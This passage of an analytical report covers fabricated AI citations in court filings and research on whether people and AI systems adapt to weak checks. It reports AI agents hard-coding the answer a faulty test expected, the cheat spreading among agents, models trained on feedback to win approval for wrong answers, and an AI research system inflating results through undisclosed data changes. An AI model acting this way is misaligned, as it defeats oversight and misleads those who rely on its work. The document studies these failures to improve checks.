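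Local lawyers are especially exposed to this risk. A lawyer from another state usually can't appear in a case without a local colleague, who may see the brief only just before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The court discovered the invented authorities itself.

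Other lawyers trust software to do the checking. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, outside lawyers for State Farm admitted that eight filings had cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI believed it was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations, but neither was true. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the lawyer had ChatGPT improve his drafts and then ran them through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the resulting opening brief before filing it, and 21 of its 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

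Most of the lawyers in known cases work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. This doesn't show that small firms are more careless, because they also make up much of the profession.

Even large firms with written policies on AI use have submitted AI-invented citations. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent US firms, apologised to a court for doing so in April 2026.

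A Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows in more detail how a policy can fail. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training on AI ethics. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and didn't verify the authorities himself. The brief contained invented quotations and false descriptions of real cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but excused the firm because of its safeguards.

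### Opponents who don't look, or can't

Opponents often find the fake cases, as they did in *Mata* and *Leiske*. But checking takes time they would rather use for their own arguments, and Rule 11 limits what they gain from it. An opponent who wants the court to punish the filer must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the document. If the filer withdraws it, the opponent can't pursue a penalty under that rule, even after doing the checking.

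People without lawyers are less able to check citations because they often can't afford Westlaw or Lexis. Their share of federal civil cases rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in 2025, according to Shah and Levy. If neither side has a lawyer, both may be using chatbots, and neither may be able to check the other's citations.

Invented cases sometimes reach judges because no opponent is in a position to object. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, both sides had cited invented cases. If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which leaves only the court to examine the claim.

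Even when an opponent finds an invented case, the court may not act for months. In *Doiban*, an Oregon appeal, an opponent pointed out false citations in April 2025. The lawyer who had used them ignored the complaint in his reply and addressed it only when the judges questioned him in November. The court imposed a $10,000 penalty the following March.

### When the court's own order is wrong

Judges in many US courts ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, which the judge can edit or sign as it stands. This saves time, but if the judge signs without checking the draft, any mistake the lawyer made becomes part of the ruling.

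That seems to have happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. The wife asked a trial court to reopen the case because she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals observed that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. The lawyer's appeal brief contained 11 more citations, out of 15, that were either invented or irrelevant, and cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. The appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

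The error was discovered only because the wife appealed and somebody looked up the citations. A losing party who couldn't afford an appeal would have remained bound by the order.

Mistakes can also start in a judge's own office. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that were not in the cited decisions. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted a state law. The judges later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT on Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on Wingate's order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

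These cases show that the last check sometimes depends on the parties, though they don't show how often judges rely on invented law. If an invented case first appears in the ruling, the lawyers have had no earlier chance to object to it.

### Real cases that don't support the argument

A lawyer can search for a case name and still miss a false account of what the court decided. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) counted 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database. Of these, 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Some of those 933 also involved invented cases.

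*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in real filings into five types, which differ in what a person needs to detect them.

| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | A search of a case database |
| The name and reference number belong to different cases | A Pennsylvania case with the number of a New York one | The same search, with a comparison of the two |
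| The page number is wrong | Page 511 instead of 514 | The official page numbers, which free databases often lack |
| The quotation is wrong | Words that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | The full text of the decision |
| The description is wrong | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation that it doesn't contain | A careful reading of the decision and the argument |

If, hypothetically, a search takes two minutes and a careful reading takes 30, a lawyer needs 40 minutes to confirm that 20 cases exist and ten hours to read them. Two people can also honestly disagree about what a decision means, so a misleading description is harder to prove than an invented case.

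AI models are prone to this kind of error because they tend to choose the closest available case instead of reporting that none fits. Demir gave six language models, most of them cheap, passages from court opinions and asked which of several summaries described the decision each passage cited. The correct answer to 1,670 of the 5,314 questions was "none", but the models chose a summary in 38% to 86% of those questions.

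Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could find the errors, using 1,300 short passages. With access to legal databases, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the false citations. But it scored only 55.0% on a measure that also penalises false alarms. This implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong, so a court clerk using it would still have a lot to check.

Errors can also survive a correction. When opponents exposed the invented quotations in *Leiske*, the lawyer filed a new version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. His clients still won the dispute, but the judge knew about the errors by then, so the win doesn't mean that the false citations helped. A brief can contain false law and still argue for the right result, which is one reason a win rate alone wouldn't show whether courts favour unsound work.

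### Have heavier penalties helped?

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. The largest in a US case involving lawyers is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, and most of it covers the other side's legal fees. Courts have also suspended lawyers, removed them from cases and referred them to professional regulators. A federal judge in Alabama said in July 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough. The following February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

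The typical penalty is much smaller. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, 158 (27%) led to a payment of more than $1, and the median payment was $3,000. Whether penalties of this size make checking worthwhile depends partly on how often AI invents cases. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT to write the same 92 legal documents. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a late 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced.

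Suppose a brief has ten citations, and checking that they exist takes 50 minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $250. At an error rate of 6.57%, about half of unchecked briefs would contain at least one false citation, if the errors were independent. With a $3,000 fine, checking would save money if courts caught and fined more than about a sixth of those briefs. At an error rate of 1.23%, about 12% of unchecked briefs would contain a false citation, and courts would have to catch and fine about seven in ten of them to make checking worthwhile. Lawyers therefore have less financial reason to check as models make fewer errors.

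This calculation leaves out a lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers know the risk, and a heavier penalty won't deter those who believe the software has already checked the cases.

The count began to fall in 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools.

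Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The database had an estimated 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now has about 944 from before 2026, so about a quarter of those were missing then. The fourth-quarter figure is therefore a poor guide, but he has had almost two months to add cases from the third quarter. Judges may also be writing about the problem less often now that it is familiar, which would reduce the count even if the number of false citations stayed the same.

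If heavier penalties strongly deterred lawyers, their share of the cases should have fallen, because courts are often more lenient with people who represent themselves. For example, New York judges have not imposed large fines on self-represented people, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). But lawyers' share of the US cases involving either group was 40% in October 2025, when Cronkite News (2025) reported 128 lawyers and 189 self-represented people, and it was still 40% a year later. This is weak evidence against strong deterrence, since lawyers may have started using AI more over the same period.

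### Do certificates make lawyers check?

Some courts now require a promise that the cited cases are real. Since December 2024, whoever signs a written argument in an Ontario civil case must certify that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Texas and California are considering similar rules.

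A certificate could remind a busy lawyer to check, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse. But it adds little to the duty lawyers already have, and the Fifth Circuit decided against adopting one because it thought the existing rules were sufficient. The federal court for eastern Texas already had a rule requiring lawyers to verify AI output when a lawyer there filed a document, drafted with Claude, that cited two nonexistent cases. The court fined him $2,000 in November 2024.

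Other courts require filers to disclose any use of AI, so that judges know which documents to examine closely. A lawyer cited in heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* doubts that this is useful, because ordinary legal software now includes AI, so almost every document would need a label.

It's too early to tell whether Florida's rule works. The worldwide count was already falling when the court adopted it, and many later rulings concern documents that lawyers had filed months before. Ontario's rule is older, but it took effect before the 2025 surge, so there were few earlier cases to compare with. It didn't stop the problem, though. About five months after it took effect, a Toronto judge in *Ko v. Li* found nonexistent cases in a lawyer's written argument.

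The English ruling in *Ayinde* didn't end the problem either, since most of the incidents on Lee's list came to light after it. But nearly two thirds of the people on the list had no lawyer, and a ruling about lawyers' professional duties would not have applied to them.

The United States has no central record of penalties for AI errors, so researchers can't easily compare courts that adopted a rule with courts that did not. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), an opinion article by the law professor Oliver Roberts, proposes that federal courts publish figures on these penalties, as they already do for some bankruptcy cases. The figures would help, but they would cover only the cases that judges notice. To learn whether Florida's rule makes lawyers check their citations, researchers would have to look up the citations in random samples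 of briefs from before and after the rule took effect, and from a state without such a rule.

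## Do people and AI systems adapt to what gets accepted?

A rule like Florida's improves future briefs only if lawyers respond to it, and a weak standard attracts more faulty work only if submitters learn what it lets through. The best evidence of such responses comes from AI systems, because researchers can change the standard and rerun the same system. For people, much of the argument still rests on mathematical models in which the response is assumed rather than observed.

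### An accepted cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how AI agents behave when they can see what an automated check accepts. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Honest agents reported the problem or submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, while cheating agents typically wrote code that recognised that test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected.

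This standard accepts programs that cheat and rejects every correct one, so its acceptance ratio is infinite, the strongest possible bias towards unsound work.

The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

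Agents didn't need an example to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams whose members weren't told this and had no earlier work to look at.

With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so a capable model doesn't necessarily copy behavior that gets accepted.

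### Why rejecting the cheat isn't enough

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The odds of copying it were about 22 times higher when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected, had its acceptance reversed or had no label. But many agents copied rejected cheats too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated.

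A nearly perfect reviewer can therefore keep cheats out of the accepted work without stopping agents from producing more. But most checks miss far more than 1 in 172. Suppose a reviewer accepts all honest work and misses 10% of cheats. If 4 of every 100 submissions are cheats, cheats make up 0.4% of the accepted work. If 34 are, the share rises to 4.9% with the same reviewer. Stricter acceptance lets through a smaller fraction of faulty work, but the total also depends on how much is submitted.

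It isn't clear how many of the 59 agents copied what they saw, because Vaid lists no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat for that experiment. In other experiments, the cheating rate among agents that saw no cheat ranged from almost zero to 44%.

A rejected cheat can still spread because it shows other agents how to pass the test. Vaid gave agents working alone a cheat that worked, without saying where it came from or whether anyone had accepted it, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Rejected code stays in the record, so deleting it might help, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

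Warnings worked best before the check had accepted anything. When the record carried no labels, an honest agent's chat message about the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating was often short-lived. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, who could see their neighbours' unlabelled code. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

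### What a wrong answer has to cost

Training changes the model itself, unlike Vaid's experiments. Developers adjust the model until its answers score well, so the scoring rule acts as an acceptance standard, and the effect lasts beyond one conversation.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose taking off points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

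Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. On average, the guess earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × L

Suppose a model's guess has a 20% chance of being right, a right answer scores 1 point, and abstaining scores 0. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, which beats abstaining. At a penalty of 0.25 points, the two score the same on average. Above that, guessing scores worse than abstaining, and at a penalty of 1 it loses 0.6 points on average. More generally, a guess with probability p of being right beats abstaining only if the penalty is below p/(1 − p). A penalty of 1 therefore discourages answers that are less than 50% likely to be right, a penalty of 3 those below 75%, and a penalty of 9 those below 90%.

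Models respond to a stated penalty, but not enough. In a later version of the work, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models from 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and told them the penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong.

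*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scoring rule changes what a model learns. The training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one version, a correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored −1. A wrong answer and "I don't know" therefore got the same score, so the model had no reason to prefer abstaining. In the other version, "I don't know" scored 0, between a wrong answer and a correct one.

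The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged over four tests in which it could consult retrieved documents. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| "I don't know" scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

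This is observed adaptation, since changing the reward changed how the same starting model behaved. It also shows why developers might keep the rule that encourages guessing. On a test that counts only correct answers, the model that almost never abstains scores 52.2, while the more cautious model scores 44.4. The cautious model scores higher only if the test deducts more than about 0.27 points for each wrong answer.

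Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which a model abstains so often that it stops learning, because when every sampled answer is "I don't know", none scores above the average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

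Some current leaderboards do penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right (68%) but comes third on this measure with a score of 46, which implies it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. A developer who wants to top this leaderboard has a reason to discourage guessing, but the scores can't show whether any developer changed its training in response.

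### Training a model to win approval

When no answer key exists, developers often train a model on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that sound convincing, training could make the model more convincing instead of more accurate.

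Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that language models adapted to what evaluators accepted. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised the share of wrong answers they approved from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. It raised the share of incorrect programs they approved from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved. In the programming task, the reward during training depended on only the two simplest tests for each problem, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests too.

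Later work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the model predicting people's judgements never saw the story behind the question, so the reward could hardly favour right answers over plausible ones. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

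They repeated one version of the reading task with the full story, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while getting worse at the task. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

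Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators in 2024 did approve more wrong answers, but that experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training and better evidence of what can happen when the judge can't see the material needed to check an answer.

### A game between authors and reviewers

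People on both sides of an acceptance decision can adapt. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between acceptance-oriented research, which aims to satisfy reviewers, and exploratory research, which pursues a contribution that reviewers may not recognise. Reviewers choose between checking the important claims carefully and relying on quick signs of merit, such as presentation or an AI-generated score. In each group, whichever practice brings greater rewards spreads.

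The table gives the paper's main example, in which an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. The last two rows show the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the research.

| | Acceptance-oriented | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acceptance with careful review | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance with quick review | 65% | 45% |
| Author's gain if all reviews are careful | 0.35 | 0.45 |
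| Author's gain if all reviews are quick | 0.55 | 0.25 |

If a quarter of reviews are quick, both kinds of research bring the author 0.40. Above a quarter, acceptance-oriented research brings the author more, even if most reviewers are still careful. Reviewers also respond to authors in the model, because acceptance-oriented research is assumed to add to their workload and make the time saved by a quick review more valuable. In the example, quick review becomes the better choice for reviewers once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research.

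The community has two stable states because nobody gains by switching alone. In one, authors explore and reviewers check carefully, while in the other, authors write for acceptance and reviewers rely on quick signs of quality. A community can stay in the worse state even if most members would prefer the better one.

Both states have the same acceptance rate, 65%, so counting publications wouldn't reveal the difference between them. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the accepted work is worth 40% less in the worse state. This loss depends on the assumed value of the papers. If acceptance-oriented papers were instead worth 20% more than exploratory ones, the same behaviour would produce more value.

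Small reforms may fail in this model because they don't change which behaviour the incentives favour. Suppose every volunteer reviewer relies on quick signs, and the conference pays other people to review a random share of papers carefully. Authors return to exploration only if quick reviews decide less than a quarter of the papers, so the paid reviewers must decide more than 75%. Rewarding careful reviewing also works, and the reward can be temporary if it lasts until enough people have switched. But if authors can produce acceptance-oriented papers at twice the rate of exploratory ones, the better state of exploratory papers and careful reviewing is no longer stable, because acceptance-oriented papers then bring more reward per hour, as they did for the careless author.

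All of this adaptation occurs in a model, and Liu, Wang and colleagues chose its numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from a real conference. The cycle also depends on both links. When they removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers' workload, careful review recovered from both of the starting points they tested. Acceptance-oriented research can be sound and exploratory research can be wrong, so the model is more directly about what researchers choose to study than about whether they check their work.

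### Have people changed their habits?

Some evidence suggests that people respond to what institutions reward. Vaid cites experiments in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. Business schools that had responded to a journal ranking later sent more papers to *Organization Science* than comparable schools did. That is a response to a career reward, and it doesn't show that authors learned which errors reviewers miss.

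Submissions can also change without anybody changing their habits. They got worse this way in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of laboratories, and they could improve at a journal that starts checking references if careless authors send their papers elsewhere. To find out whether authors had changed their habits, researchers would have to follow the same authors across journals.

Kim, Deng and colleagues found that more reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning looked fully human-written under a ban on AI than under a looser policy, even though the conference's enforcement system flagged very few reviews. Some of the difference may come from who reviewed under each policy, because the trial randomised papers, not reviewers. Many reviewers ignored the ban, and those who complied may not have checked the papers any more carefully.

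## Which checks make errors surface?

A ban on AI can change how people write without making them check anything. A rule that targets one kind of error is easier to judge, because researchers can count how often that error gets through with and without the rule.

### Looking up every reference

In 2026 the programme chairs of ACL, a leading language processing conference, used software to check the citations in the final versions of papers they had already accepted. Experts looked up every citation the software flagged and confirmed that more than 100 papers cited work that didn't exist. The chairs rejected these papers, though they knew some authors might have booked their travel. Authors who still want to publish them have to resubmit through the normal process.

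Reviewers had spotted many nonexistent references at an earlier stage, and the organisers rejected those submissions too. The reviewers did better than Xu and colleagues' small survey would suggest, but they still missed more than 100 affected papers. Sakai and colleagues blame time pressure. Reviewers in this field often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics, and if they are late, the organisers may reject their own submissions. This gives them little reason to spend two hours looking up references.

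The late check wasted a lot of reviewers' work. If each paper had three reviewers, they wrote more than 300 reviews of papers that the conference then rejected. The chairs say they used the software once the papers no longer had to be anonymous.

ICLR also screened its 2026 submissions. Its software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs therefore looked at the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all by hand, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and gave authors a way to appeal. It desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, some for breaking other rules, so at most 4% were desk-rejected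 for fabricated references.

Neither conference published a false-alarm rate. In other audits, the share of flagged references that turned out to be fabricated ranged from about 6% to an estimated 91%.

False alarms matter because genuine references far outnumber fabricated ones. Suppose a hypothetical conference receives 20,000 papers with 40 references each, and 0.3% of the references are fabricated. Its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It would flag about 2,160 fabricated references and 15,950 genuine ones, so only 12% of its warnings would be right. Checking every flagged reference, at three minutes each, would take about 900 hours. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.2% of genuine references, checking would take about 190 hours. The scan costs a few cents per paper, so people's time is the main expense.

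These checks can't detect when a citation points to a real source that doesn't support the claim. They may even make this error more common, because an author whose reference gets flagged can replace it with the most similar real paper and leave the claim as it was. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

EMNLP, another language processing conference, plans harsher penalties. GPTZero, whose software it will use, says the scan will cover every reference in every submission and that senior organisers will verify whatever it flags. One unverifiable reference could get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from submitting to the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Sakai and colleagues found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that EMNLP accepted in 2025. A new count would show whether the problem had shrunk, but not whether authors had become more careful, since they can run a reference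 checker themselves and fix only what it finds.

Detection also achieves less when nobody has decided what to do about the errors it finds. Outsiders found the fabricated references in NeurIPS 2025 papers only after the conference had accepted the papers. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests from the NeurIPS board's response that the board didn't know whether to retract such papers, let authors correct them or leave them alone.

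### Telling reviewers what to look for

Clinical trials have another kind of outside record, the registry entry that states the planned main outcome. One trial registered patients' visual acuity after six months as its main outcome, but the published paper reported how many people had become short-sighted within three years. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which gives this example, combined results on 6,314 studies, most of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% had at least one discrepancy in a main outcome. Some authors may have had good reasons and explained the change, but many of the articles it drew on didn't record whether they had.

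Mathieu and colleagues found that most of the reviewers they surveyed hadn't looked at a trial's registration, so they suggested that journals send reviewers a link to it or the registered information itself.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested almost exactly that in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. The 13 participating medical journals first reviewed papers as usual, then switched one at a time, in random order, to sending reviewers a data sheet. It gave the trial's registration date, its enrolment start date and the main outcome registered when enrolment began. Editors could see the sheet too. The reviewers didn't know they were part of a study.

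Two assessors then compared the published papers with the registry, without knowing which papers had come with a data sheet. In the ordinary phase, 40 of 105 papers (38%) reported a main outcome that matched one clearly registered in advance. In the data-sheet phase, 27 of 68 (40%) did. After allowing for the study's design, the statistical model estimated that data sheets lowered the match rate by 6 percentage points, with a range from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The trial therefore found no benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

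Reviewers could also do little to make a failing paper pass. A paper failed if the researchers had registered the trial late, which no reviewer can undo. It would also have failed if the author had responded to a reviewer by openly explaining a changed outcome, even though the explanation would have helped readers. The data sheets could therefore have made some papers more honest without affecting the result.

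Explicit instructions to reviewers haven't helped much. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten details that authors often leave out. The email explained each detail and told reviewers to ask for any that were missing. Among 243 published trial reports, those whose reviewers got the email adequately covered 69.3% of the ten details, compared with 66.6% for the rest. Among 178 published protocols, which set out a trial's plan, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The trials were large enough to make a gain of more than about 8 points unlikely for trial reports and more than about 6 points unlikely for protocols.

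### Giving one person the job

The same kind of check worked better when it was one person's only task. In Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, a doctoral student who had studied reporting guidelines for two years checked eight items in trial reports submitted to *BMJ Open* and wrote specific requests for the authors. For example, if a paper said only that a trial was "double-blind", he asked exactly who hadn't known which treatment each patient received. The editor sent these requests with the ordinary reviews.

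After one round of revision, these papers covered an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for papers that had only ordinary reviews. Each check took 87 minutes on average. Checking 1,000 papers a year would take 1,450 hours, a little less than one full-time job.

The trial covered only 24 papers at one journal, with one checker. Editors rejected six of the papers before revision, so the researchers had to assign them scores by formula. The result measures how completely the papers described their trials, not whether those trials were sound, because authors can fully describe a badly run trial. It also doesn't show why this check did better than the emails. The difference could be because the student was an expert in the guidelines, had no other reviewing to do, or put the requests in a form that authors could follow directly.

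*Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a similar approach to trial registrations. For 21 manuscripts at two journals, reviewers had only one job, which was to compare the paper with its registration. Their first checklist covered 18 features and took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial and 210 minutes for a study registered on the Open Science Framework, a general research platform. The team then cut the checklist to eight questions, and the median times fell to 28 and 50 minutes. Authors acted on most of the comments.

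This study tested only whether the process was practical. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that dedicated reviewers would have succeeded where the data sheets failed. Two people who used the original checklist on the same paper often disagreed, especially about how serious a discrepancy was. The registrations were also vaguer than the team had expected. For instance, a plan to measure "patient wellbeing" would fit almost any outcome reported later.

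Recruiting journals was hard too. The team invited 18. Five agreed, and only two sent any papers. The invitations went out in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have discouraged some editors.

### Opening the records behind a paper

A registration records a few decisions that researchers made before a study began. When AI runs the research, the software can log almost every decision, along with the code and the results of experiments left out of the paper. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether these records, called *artefacts*, reveal faults that the paper does not show.

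Researchers studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results. To make sure neither had seen the answers in training, the researchers invented a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into two groups. For example, the rule might put a string in one group if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red, and in the other group if not.

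In one test, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) secretly gave 20% or 30% of the examples the wrong label, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. But in an earlier version of the study, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In these runs it had used only part of the data or made up new data, though it hadn't looked at the test answers. Its papers didn't always mention the changes to the data, so a reviewer with only the paper could take the result as excellent.

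Another test examined how the systems chose which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers normally develop a method on one set of data and keep another set for a single final test. If they choose among many methods by their final scores, they will tend to pick one that got lucky. The study's researchers gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the order of the final scores and left everything else the same. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the candidate that did worst in development, but after the reversal it chose that candidate 49% of the time. The resulting paper could report the winning score accurately and still mislead readers, because they wouldn't know about the other four experiments.

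For the audit itself, Luo and colleagues collected projects with and without each of five faults, in equal numbers:

- a poor choice of test datasets
- test data that leaked into training
- misuse of the measures of success
- selection of results by their final scores
- undisclosed changes to the data

Some of the faults had arisen naturally, and the researchers inserted others, for example by changing the code so that the program trained on the test data. A language model looked for each fault, with instructions on how to recognise it. It was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, barely better than a coin toss, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

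Those percentages combine missed faults with false alarms, which matter differently to an editor. The 2025 version, which covered four of the faults, gives both rates. The table's rates for the 2026 version are rough calculations from its overall scores. The last column shows what the acceptance ratio would be if an editor accepted every project the audit didn't flag.

| What the auditor saw | Faulty projects flagged | Clean projects flagged | Acceptance ratio |
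|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only, 2025 | 47% | 44% | 0.95 |
| Paper, logs and code, 2025 | 78% | 30% | 0.31 |
| Paper only, 2026 | About 34% | About 26% | 0.90 |
| Paper, logs and code, 2026 | About 79% | About 16% | 0.25 |

The records therefore turned an almost useless filter into a fairly strong one, but it would still flag honest researchers. If an editor ran all five audits on a clean project and the audits' errors were independent, the project would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone would have to investigate each warning before rejecting anything.

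The experiment tested an AI auditor with and without the records, so it doesn't show that human experts do no better than chance with the paper alone. The auditor also had instructions written for exactly the faults in the test. Luo and colleagues warn that it may miss unfamiliar faults, or deliberate misuse that leaves no trace in the logs. Submitters supply the logs, so a dishonest submitter could delete the failed experiments first.

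Journals that ask for these records can leave most of the reading to AI, and authors can run the same audit before they submit. Storing complete logs takes space, though, and companies may not want to reveal how their systems work. When people do research by hand, much of the record may not exist.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics allows a stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program then checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, however plausible it sounds or famous its author is.

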